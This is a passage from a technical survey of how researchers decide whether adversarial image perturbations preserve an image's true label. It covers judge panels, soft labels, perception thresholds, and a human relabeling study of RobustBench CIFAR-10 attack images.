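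They applied the method to photographs of 419 skin conditions. In at least a quarter of the cases, the certainty of the most likely diagnosis was well below 100%. A classifier's accuracy varied by up to four percentage points depending on which plausible set of labels they used. Two dermatologists reviewed some of the least certain cases and attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive pictures, and only a little to mistakes. On CIFAR-10H, which has 51 answers per image, only 178 of the 10,000 images had a certainty below 99%. So for small photographs of everyday objects, 50 judges are nearly always enough to establish the most common answer.

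Later work gives different estimates of how many judges are enough, because the tasks differ. In *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), where people marked objects in images, agreement improved quickly with the first few raters and only slowly beyond six to eight. Agreement fell when the raters followed two different conventions. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which concerns measuring how polarised opinion is, reports little gain beyond 20 annotators and some variability that no number of annotators removed. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) warns that ignoring each rater's habits makes small panels look better than they are. Accounting for these habits raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset.

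A strict or confused annotator affects every image they label. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, found that under majority voting, the ranking of AI systems often depended on which annotators took part. Their alternative method estimates which answers each annotator tends to confuse and gives a system partial credit on uncertain items. This helps when a few annotators confuse lizards with chameleons, but not when nearly all of them do.

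Another approach lets the classifier return a set of labels instead of one. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to choose how large the sets must be to contain the true label at a promised rate, such as 90%. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) shows that sets tuned on majority votes can contain the true label much less often than promised. Its remedy uses several human answers per image, but the theoretical guarantee drops from 90% to 80%. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) restores the 90% guarantee with a different statistical tool. These guarantees assume that the test images come from the same source as the labelled examples, so they don't apply to images an attacker has altered.

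### Four rules for judging an attack

Let $p(c)$ be the share of people who assign class $c$ to the original image $x$, and $q(c)$ the share who assign it to the altered image $x'$. The model classifies $x'$ as $f(x')$. There are at least four ways to decide whether the attack succeeded.

**Same most common class.** This is the labelling part of the SCOOTER definition. People's top answer must stay the same, and the model must give a different one:

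$$\arg\max_c q(c) = \arg\max_c p(c) \neq f(x')$$

As in the earlier example of the blurred dog, this can count the model's answer as an error even when almost half of people agree with it.

The rule can also reject an attack that barely changed people's answers. Suppose 45% of people call the original a cat, 40% a dog and 15% a fox, and the altered version gets 40%, 45% and 15%. The top class changes from "cat" to "dog", but this requires only one person in twenty to change their answer.

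**A limit on the distance between the answers.** A researcher can instead require the two distributions to be close. A simple measure is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$d(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |p(c) - q(c)| \le \delta, \qquad f(x') \neq \arg\max_c q(c)$$

In the example, the differences are 0.05, 0.05 and 0, so the distance is 0.05 and the attack passes with a limit of 0.1. Pavlovic and colleagues compare people with models using another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_c p(c)\log\big(p(c)/q(c)\big)$. It is about 0.006 here, but it becomes infinite if even one person chose a class for the original that nobody chose for the altered version, which happens often with five judges.

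A limit on distance checks whether the attack preserved people's answers, but it does not make the test of the model fairer. If the model answers "cat" for the altered picture, this rule counts that as an error, even though 40% of people gave the same answer.

**Few people chose the model's answer.** This rule looks only at the altered image and counts an error if the share of people who agree with the model is at most some small $\tau$, such as 5%:

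$$q\big(f(x')\big) \le \tau$$

This rule avoids counting a reasonable answer as an error, but it also accepts images that nobody can recognise. If people's guesses are scattered over a dozen classes, almost any answer the model gives will count as an error. The rule also accepts an image that has clearly changed from a cat to a dog, provided the model calls it a truck. The model is wrong in that case, but the attack has not preserved the label.

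**A set of acceptable classes.** Beyer and colleagues accept any of several correct labels. With soft labels, a class could be acceptable if at least a share $\alpha$ of people choose it:

$$f(x') \notin A(x'), \qquad A(x') = \{c : q(c) \ge \alpha\}$$

If the set of accepted classes is empty, the researcher discards the image. Volkov and colleagues also add every class that means the same as an accepted one, so a model that answers "notebook" for a laptop is right. Accepting any class in the set suits pictures with several objects, especially if $q(c)$ is the share of people who answer "yes" to a separate question about each class. But if an attack changes a model's answer from "desk" to "lamp" when both are accepted, the change doesn't count as an error, even if the model's user needed to know about the desk.

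The table applies the rules to five cases, with $\delta = 0.1$, $\tau = 5\%$ and $\alpha = 20\%$. "Yes" means the attack counts as a success under that rule.

| People's answers before and after | Model's answer | Same top class | Small distance | Few agree with model | Outside acceptable set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 95, dog 5 → cat 92, dog 8 | truck | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cat 45, dog 40, fox 15 → cat 40, dog 45, fox 15 | cat | no | yes | no | no |
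| Cat 90, dog 10 → cat 51, dog 49 | dog | yes | no | no | no |
| Cat 100 → cat 12, eleven other animals 8 each | truck | yes | no | yes | no |
| Cat 95, dog 5 → cat 5, dog 95 | truck | no | no | yes | yes |

The best way to test whether an attack fools a model while preserving the label is to require both a small distance and few people who agree with the model. Only the first of the five cases passes both tests. The acceptable set is better for testing whether the model is wrong, whether or not the attack preserved the label, because it keeps the last case and removes the unrecognisable picture.

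All the rules need more judges than a simple vote does. At the 95% confidence level, if none of five judges chose the model's answer, the true share of people who would choose it could still be as high as 45%. If none of 50 chose it, the upper limit is about 6%.

### Two votes on the same image

Chance alone can make a picture seem to change class. Suppose 55% of people see a cat in an unaltered photograph and 45% see a dog. Most judges on a panel of five will then answer "cat" with probability $P \approx 0.593$.

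Now a second panel of five looks at an identical copy. The two majorities differ if one panel chooses "cat" and the other "dog", which has probability

$$2P(1-P) = 2 \times 0.593 \times 0.407 \approx 0.48$$

The copy appears to have changed class almost half the time. Larger panels help much more when judges disagree moderately than when they are split almost evenly.

| People's split on the image | Two panels of 5 disagree | Two panels of 51 disagree |
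|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 70/30 | 27% | under 1% |
| 55/45 | 48% | 36% |

For the 55/45 image, each panel would need about 375 people to bring the chance that two panels' majorities differ down to 5%. That is rarely worth paying for, because you learn little about the picture from knowing which answer is slightly more common.

These false changes can noticeably lower a validity rate. If 20% of the photographs in a study split people 55/45 and everyone agrees on the rest, an "attack" that returned every photograph unaltered would seem to change the class of 9.7% of them. A researcher who found changed labels on 12% of the altered pictures might attribute all of them to the attack, when it caused only a small part. Having a second panel label the unaltered photographs would reveal this, because it would disagree with the first panel nearly as often.

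Measuring the distance between soft labels has the same problem. On the 55/45 image, two panels of five people differ by at least 0.2 about 75% of the time. Even with 50 people in each panel, more than a quarter of unaltered copies would exceed a limit of 0.1. The researcher should therefore estimate the average distance between two panels on unaltered images and measure how much larger it is on altered ones.

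### Should researchers leave out ambiguous images?

Researchers usually test only photographs that nearly everyone labels the same way. For SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues chose photographs that each show one ImageNet object, and the bird-or-bicycle contest excludes any picture that a judge is unsure about.

On a clear photograph, five judges are usually enough, and the four rules mostly give the same result for the original. If people can't recognise the object in the altered version, the alteration is very probably the cause.

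Clear images also make it easier to tell good models from bad ones. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare an expert's answer to the toss of a biased coin. If 60% of experts give the majority answer, another expert will match it about 60% of the time, however skilled they are, while random guessing between two answers will match it 50% of the time.

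A study of chest X-rays compared three radiologists with the majority answer of five others. The three matched it about 95% of the time when the five were unanimous, but only 63% of the time when they split three to two. In detecting medical devices such as tubes, the radiologists beat two leading AI models by more than 22 points on the unanimous cases, but the models scored slightly higher on the split cases. A test made up mostly of split cases could therefore make a weak model look as good as an expert.

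However, results on clear images don't extend to ambiguous ones. If the disagreement in CIFAR-10H is typical, ambiguous images could make up around 30% of a dataset. Models may well be easier to fool on these images, and an attacker has no reason to avoid them. Suppose an attack makes a model give an answer that almost no one agrees with on 40% of the clear images and 80% of the ambiguous ones. The overall rate is $0.7 \times 40\% + 0.3 \times 80\% = 52\%$, but discarding the ambiguous images gives 40%. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) makes the related point that a classifier trained on single labels learns false confidence about images on which people reasonably differ.

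Filtering by a small vote also works poorly. If a researcher keeps only photographs on which all five judges agree, about 23% of the photographs that 95% of people label the same way will be rejected, while a third of those with 80% agreement will pass. The 80% photographs that pass look clearer than they are, because a new panel of five would be unanimous on only a third of them. If that panel sees the altered versions, the drop in agreement will look like damage from the attack. The votes used to choose the photographs should therefore not also serve as the baseline.

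Discarding images that become ambiguous only after the attack is much worse. Suppose that all 100 original images were clear, and that after the attack 50 clearly keep their class, 10 clearly change it and 40 divide the judges. If the researcher discards the 40, the validity rate is 50 out of 60, or 83%, instead of 50 out of 100, or 50%. The attack made those 40 images ambiguous, so they should count as invalid.

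Elangovan and colleagues recommend keeping all the items and reporting the results separately for each level of agreement. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) offers a single score in which a mistake counts more heavily when people agree about the item. Separate results are more informative for attacks, because a single score can't show whether an attack works on clear photographs or mainly on those people already disagree about.

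A study that compares attack methods can reasonably use only clear originals for its main result, as long as it reports how many ambiguous ones it excluded. But if a study claims to measure how safe a classifier is in use, it should include the ambiguous originals and have enough judges to establish which answers people accept.

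## How far can an image change before people see another class?

In the methods described so far, researchers ask people what a finished attack image shows. They can also measure in advance how strong a particular kind of change can be before people stop giving the original label, and then accept any attack below this threshold without asking people to label every image.

### Measuring a threshold

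The approach comes from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to what people perceive. The researcher chooses a change controlled by a single number, such as the angle of a rotation, and applies it to many photographs at several strengths. Each judge sees only one version of each photograph. For each strength, the researcher plots the share of judges who give the original label. This share usually starts near 100% and falls along an S-shaped curve.

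Some wrong answers have nothing to do with the change, so the raw shares need a correction. Suppose judges answer at random in a share $\lambda$ of the trials and choose from $k$ options. If $t$ is the share of attentive answers that match the original label, the observed share $s$ is

$$s = (1-\lambda)\,t + \frac{\lambda}{k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{s - \lambda/k}{1-\lambda}$$

For example, judges with two options might label 95% of the unaltered photographs correctly. If carelessness explains all their mistakes, they answered at random 10% of the time, since half of those answers would be right by luck. An observed share of 82% at some angle then becomes $(0.82 - 0.05)/0.9$, or about 86%. But some unaltered photographs are hard to recognise, so carelessness doesn't explain every mistake. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category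 Percepts*, measured carelessness separately, with trials that showed only a blue circle or triangle.

The researcher then fits a curve to the corrected shares. In an invented example, the share of people who keep the original label after a rotation of $a$ degrees is

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big((a-60)/8\big)}$$

Half of the judges keep the label at 60 degrees, and the 8 controls how gradually the curve falls. Solving for the angle gives $a = 60 - 8\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$.

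| Share of people who must keep the label | Largest rotation allowed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 23° |
| 95% | 36° |
| 75% | 51° |
| 50% | 60° |

About 87% of people would still give the original label to a picture rotated 45 degrees, so an attack that fools a model with that rotation would count under a 50% cut-off but not under a 95% one. The stricter cut-off excludes some fairly clear errors, while the looser one admits pictures that almost half of people label differently. The stricter one suits a researcher who wants every counted error to be beyond dispute.

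A single curve can also hide large differences between images. Suppose half of the pictures lose their label abruptly at 40 degrees and the other half at 80. At 60 degrees, an average of 50% of judges recognise a picture, even though they all recognise the same half of the pictures and none of them recognise the rest. Handwritten digits would show such differences, since a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, while a 0 stays a 0. Separate curves for each class would reveal these differences.

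People also differ in where they see one class become another. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated images of digits on neural networks' boundaries between two classes, such as 3 and 7. They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people on 19,943 of these images, and people often disagreed. A model tuned to one person's answers predicted that person's other answers about 5% more accurately than a model tuned to the whole group. Individual tuning helped for 241 of the 246 people, so at least some of the disagreement comes from stable differences between them. A threshold set for the average judge will therefore be too high for some people and too low for others.

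A falling curve shows that fewer people give the original label, but not whether they see another class or nothing recognisable. Without a "can't tell" option, people have to guess when a picture is unrecognisable, and the curve levels off near $1/k$ for $k$ choices.

### Pixel changes that influence people

A threshold for pixel changes is harder to measure because a limit on their size doesn't specify which pixels change or in which direction. Three groups used neural networks to find changes that might affect people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed people each image very briefly. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, gave people unlimited time in their main experiments. Gaziv and colleagues used adversarially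 trained networks to find the changes.

| Study | Viewing time | Largest change allowed | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 63 ms (71 ms in some sessions) | 32 of 255 levels per pixel value, or 40 in one condition | Choose one of two classes |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Unlimited | 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels per pixel value | Choose which of two images looks more like a given class |
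| Gaziv and colleagues | 200 ms | Euclidean distance of 30, with pixel values from 0 to 1 | Choose one of nine classes |

Elsayed and colleagues blurred the networks' input roughly as the eye does, then designed their changes to fool ten networks at once. Their 38 participants chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. Flickering patterns followed each picture to limit how long the brain could process it.

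As a control, the researchers turned the pattern of pixel changes upside down before adding it to the picture. This kept the amount of distortion the same, but the pattern no longer matched the picture's content. In the cat-and-dog task, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the attack images than on the unaltered ones, and 22 were less accurate on the attack images than on the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues, who reported this experiment again in 2023, estimated that the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the control.

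Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures for which neither answer was right. For example, they altered a photograph of an aeroplane towards "dog" and asked whether it showed a cat or a dog. People chose the targeted class more than half the time in all three tasks, so the pixel changes did more than make the pictures harder to see. The altered photograph still showed an aeroplane, but because people could not choose that answer, even a slight resemblance to a dog could influence their choice.

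The researchers argued that their changes preserved the true class because people with enough time generally still recognised it. Their evidence was fairly informal and included an email survey of 13 people about one picture. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran an untimed version of the cat-and-dog task with 50 people. People mislabelled 13.5% of the attack images and 8.9% of the controls, possibly because the changes hid parts of some animals. Most people still gave the original label, so the changes generally preserved the class, but perhaps not for every picture.

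In their own main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues tested for much weaker effects. In one task, people saw two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, and chose the one that looked more like a cat. The researchers had altered one version towards "cat" and the other towards a different class. With changes of at most two levels per pixel value, people chose the expected version in 52% of trials, while a neural network not used to make the images did so in 85.3%. People would score 52% if the pixel changes decided 4% of their choices and the rest were random.

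The effect was small but statistically reliable, and grew with the size of the change. However, people made few mistakes when naming the class of a single altered image, even at 16 levels. The changes therefore biased people's choices without changing the class they saw. As Dujmović and colleagues found with other adversarial images, people's agreement with a network can depend heavily on the answers they are offered. To find out whether an attack preserved the label, a researcher should ask people what the image shows, not which of two images looks more like a cat.

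Gaziv and colleagues found much larger effects. They limited changes to a distance of 30, which is small compared with the typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs. A change of 30 spread evenly over the image shifts each pixel value by about 20 of 255 levels. At this size, random changes and changes designed to fool an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. But with changes designed to fool an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original class.

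That figure alone doesn't show that people saw another class, because someone who recognised nothing and guessed among nine options would miss the original label 89% of the time. The second experiment is more convincing. The researchers chose a new class for each picture and altered the picture towards it, and people named that class in 60% of trials, when guessing would give 11%. The first effect did not depend on extremely brief viewing, since viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference in follow-up tests.

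Many of these pictures had probably changed class, at least for people who saw them briefly. Gaziv and colleagues didn't establish this for individual images, since some had answers from only two people, and people couldn't answer "none of these". The results still show that measuring a pixel threshold with random noise can be misleading, because noise of size 30 would appear harmless, while a well-chosen change of the same size can make people name a different animal.

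### When a few pixels make a new digit

Before testing classifiers on their altered digits, Tramèr and colleagues measured how often the changes made people see a different digit. Their program searched for a training image of a different digit that closely resembled the original, after small shifts and rotations. It then changed the original to look more like that image, as far as the limit allowed. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand, using an editor that enforced the limit.

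Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a label that differed from the original. This rule is demanding because a digit that became unreadable or divided the judges did not count as a success.

| Change allowed | Made by | Digits that changed class |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| Any change to a few pixels | Program | 55% |
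| Up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Program | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | Hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | Program | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | Hand | 88% |

In the second row, the successful attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. All the judges agreed on 98 out of 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

At a limit of 0.4, the result depends heavily on the search method. A researcher who relied on the program would conclude that most digits keep their class, but a person with an image editor could change the class of nearly all of them. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that a pixel limit is safe. At 0.5, the attacker doesn't need to search, because they can turn every pixel the same mid-grey, which erases the digit.

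The digits also differ in how much they can change. Tramèr and colleagues define the smallest change that gives an image $x$ a new class as

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y,\bot\}\}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change, $y$ the original label and $\mathcal{O}$ the label that people would give, with $\bot$ standing for an image that they can't label. Suppose the smallest change after which people no longer give the original label is 0.2 for one digit and 0.45 for another. A common limit of 0.3 would let an attacker change the first digit's class and would exclude many harmless changes to the second. Lowering the limit to 0.2 would protect the first digit but make the test of the second even weaker.

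In a photograph, how much can change before people see another class depends on the size of the object. Under the limit that Gaziv and colleagues used, an attacker can change every value in about 1,200 pixels by half of the full range. Those pixels could form a square of about 35 by 35 in an image of 224 by 224. A square that size would hardly matter for a bird that fills the picture, but it could completely cover one in the distance.

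Setting a separate limit for each image does not solve the problem either. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with a Euclidean size of 19. They also added random noise of the same size to the original, and the noise was invisible. A limit below 19 excludes noise that people could easily tolerate, while a limit above 19 requires the model to classify the pineapple picture as a goldfinch. The same issue affects CIFAR-10. They cite earlier work on that dataset in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled human labellers.

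### Thresholds for blur, colour and rotation

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, measured how much people tolerate eight common kinds of image change. About 2,000 people viewed pictures for 200 milliseconds each and said whether each one showed a car. For each kind of change, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet pictures, and five people labelled each picture.

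They did not express the thresholds in the settings of the image-editing program, because the same setting can have opposite effects. Brightening a dark photograph makes the objects clearer, while brightening one that is already bright makes them harder to see. Instead, they used a measure of visual change:

$$\Delta_v = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or improves the image} \\ 1 - \mathrm{VIF} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

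Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an automatic score that estimates how much of the original image's visual information remains. It equals 1 when nothing is lost, so a higher $\Delta_v$ means more damage.

Hu and colleagues sorted the altered pictures by $\Delta_v$, smoothed the results and looked for the point where accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals. They also looked for the point where people's answers stopped matching the answers for the originals, whether or not those were correct.

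| Kind of change | ImageNet: accuracy falls | ImageNet: answers change | CIFAR-10: accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Shift in red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Random colour change | 0.48 | 0.48 | – |

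(For brightness on ImageNet, the paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead of the 0.87 in its table.)

People could still tell whether a severely blurred image contained a car. Random colour changes affected them at a much lower $\Delta_v$, although the measure may underestimate how disruptive colour changes are. When contrast was changed, people's answers began to change at 0.28, but accuracy did not fall until 0.77. This can happen when a change corrects some mistakes while causing others. On CIFAR-10, though, accuracy fell at 0.63, before answers began to change at 0.86, so some of the estimates may be rather imprecise.

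The thresholds also depend on the number of answers. Suppose people label 95% of the original pictures correctly. With 100 answers at a given strength of change, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects a drop only if accuracy is 90% or lower, while with 1,000 answers it detects a drop to about 94%. A larger study would therefore tend to find a lower threshold even if people's vision were the same. Choosing a cut-off in advance, such as a loss of two percentage points, would avoid this problem.

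Telling cars from other things is also an easy task, so a threshold from it would be far too generous for many of ImageNet's thousand classes. As a photograph is blurred, people may still clearly see a car long after they can no longer tell a sports car from a convertible. Colour matters little for recognising a car, but it can help to tell a lemon from an orange.

To test whether the thresholds depended on the particular photographs, Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis on two random selections of 60% of the ImageNet pictures and got similar curves. The thresholds were different on CIFAR-10, whose images are so small that they already look blurred. For JPEG compression, for example, the threshold was 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

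Hu and colleagues then used the thresholds to test 13 models. They argue that if a change doesn't reduce people's accuracy, it shouldn't reduce the model's either. No model met this standard with 95% confidence, although some came close. On ImageNet pictures with tolerable amounts of noise, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell only from 99.5% to 99.1%. Researchers could also use the thresholds to set the range of changes for which they try to prove a certificate.

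The time limit makes the thresholds lower than they would be for people who can look carefully. *LAION-C* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which 19 people had 2.5 seconds to view each distorted picture before choosing among 16 classes. A brief test gives a cautious limit on how far an attack may change an image, because people who recognise an object after 200 milliseconds would almost certainly recognise it with more time. To show that an attack changed the class, the researcher should give people as long as they want, because a mistake after a brief glimpse may only mean that they needed another look.

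Hu and colleagues did not test rotation, and their measure would not suit it because VIF applies to changes that weaken local details or add noise. Rotation moves the details to new positions, so a score that compares the two images position by position could indicate severe damage even when everyone still recognises the picture. The angle of rotation would be a better scale, as in the invented example.

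Suitable data may already exist. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) analyses an older collection of about 83,000 human answers on pictures from 16 classes. The collection covers twelve kinds of image change, including rotation, contrast and colour, at different strengths. A researcher could use these data to plot recognition against rotation angle if the tested angles are close enough together near the point where recognition fails. The result would apply to photographs of those classes but not to digits, because a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9.

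### Noticing a change is a separate threshold

People may notice a change without seeing another class, as with the blue banana. To measure when people notice, Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions: the original and four attack images, in which each pixel value could change by at most 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255.

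People did poorly on the smallest changes, but most of them identified the altered images at 4/255, and over 80% did so at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka suggest that attacks of 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful. But in their study, as in the SCOOTER study, people did not report what the images showed, so we can't use the results to determine whether any image changed class.

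The detection rates also need a comparison with the original photographs. Four of every five images were altered, so someone who always answered "perturbed" would be right 80% of the time. Suppose people call 30% of the original photographs perturbed and 80% of those altered by 8/255. If they guess "perturbed" 30% of the time whenever they detect no alteration, they really detect $(0.8-0.3)/(1-0.3)$, or about 71%, of the alterations. The participants could also compare several versions of the same bird, which someone who sees a single attack image cannot do.

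People seem to notice changes much smaller than those that make them see another class, at least for typical attacks on ordinary networks. Most people noticed changes of 4/255 in the bird photographs, while Veerabadran and colleagues found that people rarely misnamed images with changes of up to 16/255. The two studies used different pictures and attacks, so the comparison is approximate. Limiting changes to those people don't notice would exclude many images that still clearly show their original class.

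An image can also change class without looking altered. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, and someone who had never seen the original might take the result for an ordinary 5. An image may therefore have changed class even if judges notice no alteration, especially if they see only the altered version.

### Why thresholds do not carry over to combined or generated changes

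Two changes can be harmless separately and destructive together. Suppose that a blur of strength $b$ has the same effect as a rotation of $b$ degrees in the earlier example, and that the effects add up:

$$p(a,b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big((a+b-60)/8\big)}$$

With rotation alone at $a = 36$, or blur alone at $b = 36$, 95% of people keep the original label. With both changes, only 18% do. If the two changes affected people's labels independently, about 91% would keep the original. Some changes can also cancel each other, as when an attacker darkens a picture and then brightens it. The curves for the separate changes are identical in all these cases, so people must judge images with both changes to distinguish them.

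Testing every combination of changes soon becomes impractical. Ten strengths for each of the eight changes Hu and colleagues studied would give 100 million combinations per photograph. The researcher should instead show people the combinations that the attack found, since a random sample would miss the unusual ones. Rotation alone is easier to cover, because a researcher can test closely spaced angles, and any angle an attacker picks will be close to one of them.

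Generated changes often have no natural scale of strength. A person can ask an image editor to place a lizard in snow or make its skin look metallic, but no angle or pixel distance describes both requests. A researcher could measure how far an attacker moves the numbers that an image generator takes as input, but equal movements need not look equally large to people. One movement might change the colour of a cat's fur, and another of the same size might turn the cat into a dog.

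Despite the success of Gaziv and colleagues, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for caution about using adversarially trained networks to find the point where people see another class. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two such networks disagreed, so that one might classify a picture as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, and each picture received ten answers.

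Each of the four networks matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made with it. The average over all four had to be about 50%, whatever people answered, because the two networks used to make each picture always gave opposite answers. When one matched a person's choice, the other did not. The scores were so similar that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

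A fairer test used 17 other adversarially trained networks that hadn't been used to make the pictures. On average, these networks matched people's answers 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were therefore reasonably clear to people, but the networks often put them in the wrong class. Gaziv and colleagues showed that changes found with robust networks can alter what people see, but researchers can't reliably use the networks to predict which class people will see in a generated picture.

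A model trained on people's answers to similar images might be better at estimating where people start to see another digit. Wei and colleagues compared how uncertain a network was about their generated digits with how much people disagreed about them. For one network, the rank correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.74 after training on the human answers. Such a network would need new human answers before anyone could trust it on a different generator or on images that an attacker had designed to fool it.

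## How much do changed labels distort robustness scores?

When an attack changes an image's class but the benchmark keeps the original label, the benchmark counts a correct prediction of the new class as an error. The most detailed measurement of this problem comes from a norm-bounded benchmark, where the perturbations were supposed to be too small to change any image's class.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their robust accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The attacks can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The best scores were barely above 70% when *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) investigated why progress was so slow.

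### A human check of 2,629 attack images

Bartoldson and colleagues set a new robustness record with a large network trained mostly on synthetic images. It classified 93.68% of the unaltered test images correctly, and 73.71% under AutoAttack. It got 2,629 images wrong under attack, including 632 that it also misclassified without one.

Three members of the research team labelled the attack versions of all 2,629 images. They chose one of the ten classes for each image and rated their confidence as low or high. GPT-4 served as a fourth judge. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions. On average, they gave the original label to about 64% of the attack images, and GPT-4 gave it to 44%.

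Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one judge gave it with high confidence. They wanted to exclude lucky guesses but keep images in which someone could clearly see the labelled object. If four judges guess at random among ten classes, the chance that two or more pick the original label is about 5%.

By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. For about 284 of the invalid images (39%), most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images "deceptive" because they clearly show something else, such as a dog where the original showed a horse. They call the other invalid images ambiguous.

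### Correcting the score

Removing the invalid images leaves the number of correct answers unchanged but makes the test set smaller:

$$\frac{7{,}371}{10{,}000} = 73.7\% \qquad\qquad \frac{7{,}371}{10{,}000 - 727} = \frac{7{,}371}{9{,}273} = 79.5\%$$

The invalid images make up 27.7% of the 2,629 images that the network got wrong, but only 7.3% of the whole test set. Even after the correction, the network fails on about one in five images, so changed labels explain only a modest part of its error rate.

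Discarding the deceptive images slightly understates the network's accuracy, because its answers on those images matched the answers most people gave. Counting those 284 answers as correct and discarding only the other 443 invalid images gives 7,655 out of 9,557, or 80.1%, which is hardly different.

A more serious gap in the correction is that no one checked the 7,371 images that the network got "right". A network can also keep its original answer after the class has changed. This happened when Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by hand, and their certified classifier agreed with people only 12% of the time. Such errors are probably much rarer under AutoAttack, which searches for changes that alter the network's answer. But if they occurred in 2% of the 7,371 images, the corrected score would fall from 79.5% to 77.9%.

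### Is 90% the human limit?

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how well people would do on the whole benchmark. Their judges recognised an average of about 1,675 of the 2,629 images. If people would label all the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy would be

$$\frac{7{,}371 + 1{,}675}{10{,}000} \approx 90.5\%$$

Removing the invalid images raises the estimate to 96.5%. The paper says roughly 10% of the attack images no longer fit their labels, a figure that comes from the average human error in the first estimate. That error includes mistakes some judges made on valid images, so it is higher than the 7.3% given by the validity rule.

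The assumption about the 7,371 images is generous. If people mislabelled 3% of them, the estimate would drop to 88.2%. The estimate also depends on which network the attack was built to fool. Changes of this size that fool an ordinary network hardly affect people, so the same calculation for an undefended network would give a figure close to people's accuracy on unaltered photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the estimate does not describe how people would do against an attack designed to fool them.

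They give the estimate more weight because it matches a prediction from a separate experiment. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms approach zero and only $E$ remains. For synthetic training images as good as real ones, the fitted value of $E$ was 0.48. The straight line $1.2575 - 0.7496L$ converts a loss $L$ to an accuracy, which gives a limit of 89.8%.

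The close match with 90.5% is partly luck. Another formula fitted to the same kind of data gives $E = 0.52$, or a limit of 86.8%. Both formulas also extrapolate far beyond any network trained so far. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. Still, both experiments put the limit below 100%, and the invalid images are a plausible reason.

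A network that scored 90% on the benchmark could still classify images very differently from people. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and estimated in how many independent directions these images vary. The estimate was about 10 for real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary network, and about 250 for the most robust networks. Most of the images they sampled from the networks' sets looked like noise to people. The benchmark would not detect this because it tests only images close to real photographs.

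### Why the invalid share can grow as models improve

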